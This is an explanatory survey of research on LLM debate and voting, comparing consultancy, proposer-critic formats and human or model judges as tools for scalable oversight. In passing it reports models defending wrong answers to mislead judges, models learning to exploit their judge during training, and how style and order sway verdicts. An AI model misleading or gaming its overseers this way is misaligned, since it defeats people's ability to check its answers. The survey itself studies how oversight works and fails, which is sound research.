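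Playing any character seems to make a small model less accurate, and varying the characters recovers part of the loss. Teams of three nearly identical characters did even worse than varied teams, losing 4.3 points on school mathematics and 7.3 on common sense. The loss was smaller for more capable models.

A Zen master is an unlikely choice for solving equations, so this result is weak evidence about sensible roles. Choi and colleagues tested more plausible ones. On medical exam questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% with debate and 82.4% with a vote among the same roles. The difference is five questions out of 272, and debate used at least three times as many answers. On school mathematics, a team that included a mathematician and an economist scored 93.7% with a vote and 89.0% with the best debate.

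Using different models is a more promising source of variety, since models from different developers have learned from different data. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) makes the best-known case for it. In tests of five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, debate beat a single step-by-step answer in fewer than 20% of comparisons. It also trailed sample-and-vote when both used similar numbers of model calls or tokens. Debates that mixed GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-70B did better than the average of the two models' separate debates and the average of their single answers. However, the paper did not compare these mixed debates with a vote among independent answers from the same two models, so the gain could come from combining the models rather than from discussion.

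Ferreira and colleagues ran this missing comparison on smaller models. They formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine independent answers, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. Debate scored higher than the vote in 83 of the 320 team-test combinations. The gap was almost the same on a second set of questions.

Some results favored debate. Teams of three strong models scored 0.4 points higher with debate, a small but statistically significant lead. Larger teams, made up of four different models with the weakest used twice, beat a matched vote by 2.8 points on MMLU, but they scored 1.3 points lower than the vote on school mathematics and showed no clear difference on the other two tests.

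Mixing models helped even without discussion. On some knowledge tests, teams of weak and middling models scored at least 10 points higher than their best member alone. In those cases, debate raised accuracy by 13.5 points, while voting raised it by 16.4. A user with several comparable models can therefore benefit from combining their answers by vote, without a discussion.

### Different first answers and stated confidence

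Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the martingale result in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* and try to get around it in two ways. One is to start the discussion with more varied answers, by drawing ten from a model and keeping five that include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions whose starting set included a right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

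This method keeps the theorem's assumptions and changes only where the discussion starts, but it also discards information. Suppose six of ten answers are right and the other four include three different wrong answers. Keeping the five most varied answers leaves at most two right ones, so the right answer's share falls from 60% to 40% or less. The method should help on hard questions, where the right answer is rare, and may hurt on easy ones.

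Without further training, debate raised Llama's accuracy on GPQA from 29.0% with a plain vote to 32.1%, but lowered it on MMLU from 71.1% to 68.7%. Zhu and colleagues also found that the variety of the first answers was only very weakly correlated with the benefit of debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

Their other change does break an assumption. Each copy states its confidence from 0 to 10, and the others take it into account. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, right answers carry more weight, and the average belief rises from round to round. In the earlier example, if every right answer came with enough confidence to count twice, the average belief after one exchange would be 0.68 instead of 0.60.

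Untrained models are bad at stating how confident they are, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs, rewarding both right answers and confidence that matched how often the model was right. With varied first answers and trained confidence, Qwen scored 36.1% on GPQA and Llama scored 35.2%, compared with 33.5% and 29.0% for a plain vote. GPQA was not used in the training.

However, the comparison did not match budgets. The debates started from ten sampled answers and used a specially trained model. Training the models to pick the best answer, with no reward for stated confidence, brought them to 35.3% and 35.0%, so the confidence reward added less than one point. The main results also do not include a vote among the trained model's own independent answers.

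Good confidence estimates could also improve a vote without any discussion. Ferreira and colleagues tested a related idea by giving more weight to models that had scored higher on their own. This increased the vote's lead over debate in three-model teams from 1.0 to 1.4 points.

Choi and colleagues tried changing debate to favour right answers. In an idealised version, any copy that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the discussion. Average accuracy rose to about 83%, compared with 76.9% for voting, but this method requires knowing the right answer in advance. Two practical versions used the majority answer instead. In one, copies that agreed with the majority kept their answers. In the other, each copy adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30%. Both scored about 76%, which is better than ordinary debate but no better than voting.

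### Larger models and longer reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a user could give one model the whole budget to think longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared this with debate on questions that require linking several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the debates, two copies of a model answered and criticised each other's answers, and a further model call produced the final answer.

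They matched the limit on thinking tokens, which covers intermediate reasoning but not the text a model reads. The table gives the average over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One model | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

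With a limit of 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned, so debate's lead at that limit matters little in practice. With more tokens, a single model did slightly better than debate, and the gap nearly closed at the higher limits.

Tran and Kiela also use the data processing inequality from information theory to argue that messages between models cannot add information about the right answer, because they derive from information already available to a single model. The argument applies only to a model that makes perfect use of its information. Real models do not, so the experiments are more informative than the inequality. The same argument would imply that a vote among one model's answers cannot be more accurate than a single answer, but it regularly is.

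Debate got its best result in Tran and Kiela's study with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the harder set of questions, with a 5,000-token limit, Gemini scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone. But it often stopped thinking well before the limit, and making several calls led it to think more. At least part of debate's lead seems to come from this extra thinking, since the single model reached 45.5% when told to list and compare possible interpretations before answering. Tran and Kiela did not test a plain vote, but in one of their methods a judge chose among independent answers. That method and debate both averaged 42.0% at 10,000 tokens.

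Long reasoning can change how a model responds to discussion. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, the small model Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, changed its answer in only 2 to 6% of cases, while ordinary models of similar size did so in 42 to 90%. A model that rarely changes its answer loses fewer right answers in a discussion, but it also corrects fewer wrong ones. On one test, debate raised accuracy from 85% to 90% and used almost 15 times as many tokens as a single answer.

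The drawback of reading other models' messages matters most when space is limited. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) modelled a fixed window that must hold both what a model reads and what it writes. If the window holds *W* tokens, the question takes *q*, fixed instructions take *c* and each message from another model takes *m*, then each member of a group of *n* has *W* − *q* − *c* − (*n* − 1)*m* tokens left for its own reasoning. When this number falls too low, members cannot finish a solution, and adding more members makes the group worse.

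Nguyen and colleagues then compared debate with voting in 980 combinations of window size and group size, using five open models and four reasoning tests. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. With a large window, the difference nearly disappeared. They also cite work by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) in which debate did better when each model had its own window instead of a share of a common one, so the ranking can depend on how researchers define the budget.

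None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026. Tests of larger models so far don't suggest that discussion starts to beat voting as models improve, but its leads with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with teams of strong models leave the possibility open. For questions with short answers, the sensible default is a vote among independent answers, preferably from several good models. Before adding discussion, a user should test it against a vote that costs as much.

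There is much less evidence about longer answers, which a program cannot count as votes. Choi and colleagues had models discuss summaries of 30 news articles, and the best summary's overlap with a reference text barely changed from round to round. Ferreira and colleagues asked models for short biographies of computer scientists and had other models check the claims. Of the claims that could be checked, 65% were correct in nine independent biographies and 56% were correct in three written through debate. Part of this gap comes from pooling nine texts instead of three, and neither method produced a biography that a reader could rely on.

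## Having models argue before a judge

A judge can rule on answers such as code or proofs, which a program cannot count as votes. Whether a debate improves the ruling depends heavily on what the judge can see. In the experiments from 2022 to 2024, debate clearly helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge had not read, but it helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything. Elasky and colleagues later found large gains even when the judge could see everything, but only for some combinations of models.

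### Sides, turns and rounds

In the most common format, the experimenter gives each debater one of two answers to defend. One debater therefore always argues for the right answer, and a judge who ignores the arguments scores 50%, which makes the results easy to interpret. But the format needs two answers, one of them known to be right, which a user with a single unchecked answer doesn't have. It also forces one model to defend an answer it would not have given.

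Kenton and colleagues tested a freer version, called open debate. One debater defends the answer it would have given on its own, and the other must argue against that answer. The first debater chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with no hidden article. In open consultancy, where nobody opposed the choice, judges accepted it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, they rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

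Those two effects can cancel out. Suppose a model is right on 84 questions out of 100, and a judge would otherwise accept every answer. If opposition makes the judge reject a tenth of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the judge loses about eight correct verdicts and gains eight. In Kenton and colleagues' tests, open debate was no more accurate overall than open consultancy, and it was less accurate with hidden articles. The case for open debate therefore depends on accepting a wrong answer being worse than rejecting a right one.

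In the format with a proposer and a critic, the critic may agree with the proposer. The fact that it objects is therefore some evidence for the judge, which wouldn't be true if it had to object to every answer. But the critic may approve a wrong answer, and then nobody argues against it.

Debaters can write at the same time, each seeing only the earlier rounds, or they can take turns. Taking turns lets the second speaker answer the first but also gives that speaker the last word. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between the two formats. Michael and colleagues, who used human debaters, had both write their opening statements at the same time and then take turns. They showed the judge each pair of speeches only when both were finished, because the debater defending the wrong answer often took longer to write.

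In a single round, the debaters make separate statements and cannot answer each other, so rebuttal needs at least two rounds. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three, which let each debater criticise in the second round and defend itself in the third. Yet its model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the accuracy of a weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell clearly after the second. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one without a significant effect, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one turn and two.

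Human judges may need more than the opening statements. Michael and colleagues let judges end a debate whenever they liked, and in 25% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either debater had a chance to expose a lie. But without the same percentage for correct verdicts, this doesn't establish that stopping early caused the mistakes.

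The experimenter also decides what the judge may see. In the experiments with hidden texts, the debaters can quote passages, and a program marks each quotation as genuine if it matches the source word for word. Models usually get a space for reasoning that neither the judge nor the opponent reads. Word limits keep a debater from winning just by writing more. Some formats let the judge question the debaters, but in Khan and colleagues' experiments this did not change the accuracy of human judges and slightly lowered the accuracy of model judges.

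### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

The first results with human judges were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, and both attached up to three excerpts as evidence. Judges then had 90 seconds with the story. They answered worst with the story alone and best with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments to the excerpts did not help.

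This may have been because the writers worked separately and so could not point out the flaws in each other's arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added written rebuttals and gave the judges up to five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the excerpts and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

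A simpler form of help looked more promising at the time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people chat with one unreliable model before they answered hard questions. Participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided.

Michael and colleagues then hid all of the story from the judge except the passages the debaters quoted. Most of their debaters belonged to New York University's debating team. Khan and colleagues used the same kind of stories but replaced the human debaters with models. Their program generated 16 versions of each speech and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. In both studies, the experimenters assigned the sides.

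| Debaters and judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, human judge (Michael) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 debating, human judge (Michael) | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo debating, human judge (Khan) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo debating, model judge (Khan) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate probably failed to help GPT-4 in the earlier study because of GPT-4's weaknesses more than any flaw in debate. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, so consultancy with GPT-4 was an unusually safe baseline. GPT-4 was also a poor debater, and 35% of the text it quoted repeated passages the judge had already seen.

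Khan and colleagues also gave a model judge the full story, and it scored 92.5%. Their debates closed about 60% of the gap between that score and the score of a judge who had read nothing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This pattern is the best evidence from the period for the 2018 proposal's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although it comes from a single kind of question.

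Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result held on other questions. They used nine question sets, only three of which involved an article hidden from the judge. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and three of the four judges were weaker models.

Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is a weak baseline when sides are assigned. The comparison with a judge answering alone was less favourable to debate. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On the text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not gain significantly, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than they did alone.

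### What hidden evidence adds

A judge who can't see the text can do little better than guess at first, so almost any genuine quotation helps. The debater defending the wrong answer can choose misleading passages but cannot invent any. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of quotations by letting debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so much of debate's success in these experiments comes from finding evidence rather than arguing about it. Parrish and colleagues' judges, who could look at the story themselves, had also benefited from excerpts but not from arguments.

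An opponent still matters, because a consultant can leave out passages that count against its answer. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to quote that evidence.

Most of that benefit may come from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a version of consultancy in which the judge reads a case for each answer, but the two consultants do not reply to each other. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two, and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so the replies may have helped there.

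When the judge has all the information the debaters have, they can offer only reasoning, and the judge must be able to follow it. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. Eleven of the errors came from the judge's own faulty logic. In many of these debates, the losing side had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use the point.

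Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results may also be weak because developers train models extensively to answer questions but hardly at all to judge debates. Judge models may therefore be better at answering questions than at judging debates, a gap that training could remove.

### Measuring verdicts on code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues retested the case where nothing is hidden from the judge, using newer models and the proposer-critic format. They scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which stays low for a judge that accepts everything.

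In an invented example, 60 of 100 answers are right and 40 are wrong. After consultancy, the judge accepts 57 of the right answers and 28 of the wrong ones. After debate, it accepts 56 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones.

| Invented figures | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 57 | 56 |
| Right answers rejected | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28 | 16 |
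| Wrong answers rejected | 12 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 80% |
| F1 for right answers | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The F1 score for one class of answers is twice the number that the judge classified correctly, divided by that doubled number plus all of the judge's errors. For wrong answers after consultancy, this is 2 × 12 / (2 × 12 + 28 + 3) = 24/55, or 0.44. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would be 60% accurate but would have a macro-F1 of 0.38, because its F1 score for wrong answers would be zero.

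The experiment used 976 programming problems, where code counts as right if it passes a set of tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and get every cell of a new grid right. In each of five pairs, a stronger model acted as both proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged. The critic read the proposer's answer and declared it right or wrong, and the two then exchanged speeches for two rounds. The main baseline was open consultancy.

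The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy, the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer, and how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Wrong answers accepted: consultancy, debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 16.0%, 8.7% | 99%, 98% |
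| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 18.3%, 8.3% | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 27.7%, 18.5% | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 13.5%, 13.5% | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3%, 14.9% | 67%, 53% |

The gains for the first three pairs were statistically significant. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues give the range as 7 to 16. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers, while the share of right answers rejected hardly changed. The other two pairs may also have gained slightly, since the tests could easily have missed a gain of less than 3 to 5 points.

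Adding another one-sided argument did not have the same effect. For the two Qwen pairs, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer. The larger judge's macro-F1 did not change significantly, and the smaller judge's fell by 5.6 points.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

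In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and a judge that read the critic's opinion scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help its judge much. Models checked answers better than they produced them in all five pairs, so this more familiar advantage did not predict where debate would help.

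In one of the programming problems, the code had to build a tree with *n* nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, because the whole tree counts 3 and each of the two end nodes counts 1. The proposer's code ruled out only totals below *n*, so it would accept 3 or 4. A judge that saw only the answer reworked the sample cases from the question and approved the code. When the critic pointed out that the minimum is 2*n* − 1, the judge worked through a new case, found that the code failed, and rejected it.

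The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, wrongly dismissed a similar objection. Its critic pointed out that a program would print 4 instead of 1 when the input was 0. The judge wrote that the code had a special rule for 0, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and call their explanation a hypothesis that fits their results. Both conditions failed together in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether either failure alone would cancel the benefit. The figures on checking are also uncertain, because one model, Claude Opus, labelled the judges' behaviour and no person verified a sample of its labels.

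If the judge only ends up matching the critic, a user who trusts the critic could accept the critic's verdict directly. A separate judge is worth having when the critic might be biased or try to mislead. The experiment provides little evidence about that case, because the instructions for the programming problems described the exchange as a collaborative review in which both participants could win.

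The size of the gain also depends on how well the judge does without help. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts for the larger Qwen pair with a stronger judge, the same model that acted as critic. They also tried simpler instructions that dropped the demands to distrust the proposer's defence and trace an example by hand. The table gives macro-F1.

| Judge and instructions | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
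|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Scores with a critic barely changed, while the baselines rose by up to 14 points. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse at assessing an answer without a critic. With the stronger judge and simpler instructions, debate's lead over consultancy was 1.9 points and no longer significant. A user who can afford a stronger judge may get most of the benefit by using one. However, simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because more of its verdicts became unreadable.

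### One written critique instead of a debate

The scores for one critique come from a shorter procedure, in which the judge rules after reading the answer and the critic's opening assessment, with no further speeches. In the three successful pairs, this procedure gave the same verdict as the full debate on 94 to 99% of questions, and the rebuttals made no measurable difference to macro-F1.

The shorter procedure uses about half as many tokens as a full debate, and fewer than consultancy. The figures below are for one question and exclude the tokens used to write the answer.

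| Debater and judge | One critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 30,600 tokens, $0.021 | 38,000 tokens, $0.035 | 60,300 tokens, $0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 43,400 tokens, $0.13 | 59,100 tokens, $0.22 | 89,900 tokens, $0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 57,200 tokens, $0.76 | 89,600 tokens, $1.48 | 107,900 tokens, $1.55 |

Elasky and colleagues cite two earlier studies of written critiques. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries. They also observed that larger models write better critiques but produce answers that are harder to criticise, so a stronger critic will not necessarily find more flaws. McAleese and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to code written by models, and found that critics sometimes report problems that do not exist.

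By the counts Elasky and colleagues report, their critics approved between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers, and a judge that relies on one critique will probably accept most of those. Right answers that drew unfounded objections made up less than 2% of all answers on the puzzles, but between 3% and 11% on the programming problems. A false account of what some code does can convince a judge that does not run it.

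Rebuttals should help with unfounded objections by letting the proposer answer them, but these exchanges rarely changed the verdict in the successful pairs. In one case, a critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that updates a counter, and concluded that the program failed. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated the same trace. In the smaller Qwen pair, rebuttals changed 13% of the verdicts, mostly from rejection to acceptance, and left the error rate almost the same.

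These tasks suit a short procedure, because a single failing input or mismatched square can show that an answer is wrong. A reply may be more useful when the objection is to an experiment's design, because such an objection often depends on facts that the proposer can supply. For code and similar work, it is sensible to start with one critique from a model that has proved better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Rebuttals are worth adding only if a test on the user's own questions shows that they improve the verdicts. They may also help in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

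## Choosing the judge: people, weaker models or panels

A critic's sound objection helps only if the judge recognises it as sound. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a useful debate, that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. Both depend on the choice of judge, which can be a person, a model weaker than the debaters, or a panel.

### People judging unfamiliar claims

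Carro and colleagues gave the same set of debates to people and to models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of up to 100 words. The five experiments involved 507 people. In the main one, 92 people answered a question, read a debate about it on their own and answered again.

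Carro and colleagues wanted about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The researchers called those who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and randomly dropped some responses from a group if it was too large. Each person then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only supported exploratory research. The false specific statements fit the false general beliefs, so erroneous judges tended to choose them.

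Before the debate, 62% of the grounded judges and 20% of the erroneous ones were right, or 41.3% of all judges. After the debate, these figures rose to 70% and 44%, and overall accuracy was 57.6%, a statistically significant gain of 16 points. The erroneous judges improved most, but were still right less often than random guessing would be. Overall accuracy depends on the mix of judges as well as on the difficulty of the questions. If nine-tenths of the judges had been grounded, the same rates would have given 58% before and 68% after, a gain of only 10 points.

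Another 80 people questioned a consultant, which argued for an assigned statement, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. With so few judges, the difference between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy could be due to chance. The change in accuracy within the group that read a debate is stronger evidence for debate.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 121 claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, citing both reliable and unreliable web sources that the judges could not open. The judges could question the debaters during the three rounds. The study covers 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

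The last two columns of the table follow from the figures in each study.

| Human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (Carro) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 11% | 35% |
| Consultancy (Carro) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 44% | 41% |
| Debate (Rahman) | 63.2% | 70.1% | 15% | 45% |
| Consultancy (Rahman) | 61.4% | 60.0% | 31% | 46% |

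In both studies, people corrected their wrong answers about as often after consultancy as after debate, but they abandoned right answers far more often when nobody opposed the consultant. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. An opponent seems to help mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers.

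As with discussion among models, these rates imply that debate stops helping judges above a certain starting accuracy, about 77% for Carro and colleagues' judges and 75% for Rahman and colleagues'. Reading a debate might make people who start above that level less accurate, although knowledgeable people are probably also harder to mislead.

The studies differ on who benefits most. In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about 7 points from debate. The sceptics started at 62% and the mainstream judges at 64%, so the sceptics' general views had little effect on their answers about specific claims. Debate beat consultancy by 15 points for mainstream judges but by only a non-significant 5 points for sceptics.

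Differences between the judges weaken Rahman and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and may have been better at using arguments, although their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher than in the consultancies.

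Consultancy also made people overconfident. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell. After debates, confidence was a better guide to accuracy. Keeping only verdicts with confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but left only 28% of the verdicts. Khan and colleagues also found that confident verdicts were reliable in debates about stories hidden from the judges.

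### When the judge already trusts the model

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. People who check a model's answer are prone to both, because they see the answer first and usually know that the model is right most of the time. In contrast, the judges in the two studies above did not know which side the model itself would have taken.

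*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic case, using two-option questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. The researchers told 192 people that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before chatting with it, and the other half went straight to the chat. Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, though it did improve accuracy on questions the model had got wrong. In a further experiment, people checked the model's answers through online research and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

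Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data behind the good results that Bowman and colleagues got with a chat model. Those results probably came partly from people knowing facts the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A human judge therefore has to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the accuracy they would reach by accepting every answer the model gives. Where the format allows it, hiding which answer the model prefers removes one source of bias and has no drawback.

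### Models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues' eight model judges knew much more about the statements than the human judges did. The table shows the five larger models when they were not assigned a belief.

| Model judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0% | 43% |
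| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 10% | 18% |

Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant. It improved because it almost never gave up a right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up right answers at about the same rate as people did, but it started with far more of them and corrected few of its errors. Some of the correction rates are based on fewer than 20 wrong answers, so the ranking of these models is uncertain.

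Debate helped people but not most models, yet GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before it read anything, while people were right 58% of the time after a debate. Choosing the judge that debate helps most can therefore be a mistake. The relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, which left debate little to add. On questions like these, someone who only wants the right answer is better off asking a good model. A human judge is worth having when the models may not know the answer, or when the user has reason not to trust them.

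All three small models became less accurate after the debates, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Much of the decline came from the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Averaging over both orders hides this bias without correcting it. A user can detect it by running each debate in both orders, and can then discard any verdict that changes.

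Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to hold true or false general beliefs, to imitate the human groups. Among the judges with false beliefs, debate lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 17% to 6% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if given strong reasons, so these results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions more than how they revise beliefs.

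Rahman and colleagues had more success with assigned viewpoints. GPT-4o judged the COVID-19 debates correctly 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the human rate. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when it imitated individual participants, using their backgrounds and beliefs, and the debaters knew whom they were addressing. It isn't clear why imitating less accurate judges should help, and Carro and colleagues' judges did not benefit in the same way, so the method needs testing before anyone relies on it.

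For claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues used only model judges. Consultants raised the judges' accuracy when they argued for the right answer and lowered it sharply when they argued for the wrong one. Debate gave steadier results. About four-fifths of these claims were true, so a judge that accepted all of them would have scored about 80%.

### Verdicts that follow style

A judge can also respond to the style of an argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates about detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers altered the style of only one side's arguments. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story.

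Compared with an unaltered debate, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether that side was right or wrong (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges would therefore be about 17 points more accurate when the change favours the right side than when it favours the wrong one. Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of change, with estimated effects of 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment is therefore evidence that judges are sensitive to style in general, but it does not show which features of style matter.

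Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it had moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it, so their results probably overstate the effect of an average change in style. But the selected cases may be more relevant when debate is used for training, because training a model to win debates favours whatever persuades the judge. Kenton and colleagues have observed models learning to exploit their judge during training.

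Only 30% of participants correctly identified the altered side afterwards. Those who did had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though careful judges may simply be more likely to mention evidence. Asking judges to list the evidence for each side before they rule would be sensible, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether this helps.

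Speaking order appeared to affect human judges too. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, and the order within each story never changed, so the difference could have arisen because two of the stories were easier.

### What a panel adds

A vote among judges, like a vote among models, cancels out only independent errors. If all the judges share an error, a dishonest debater who can steer the argument towards it will win every time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by UK AISI researchers, discusses such errors in human judges as a weak point of debate.

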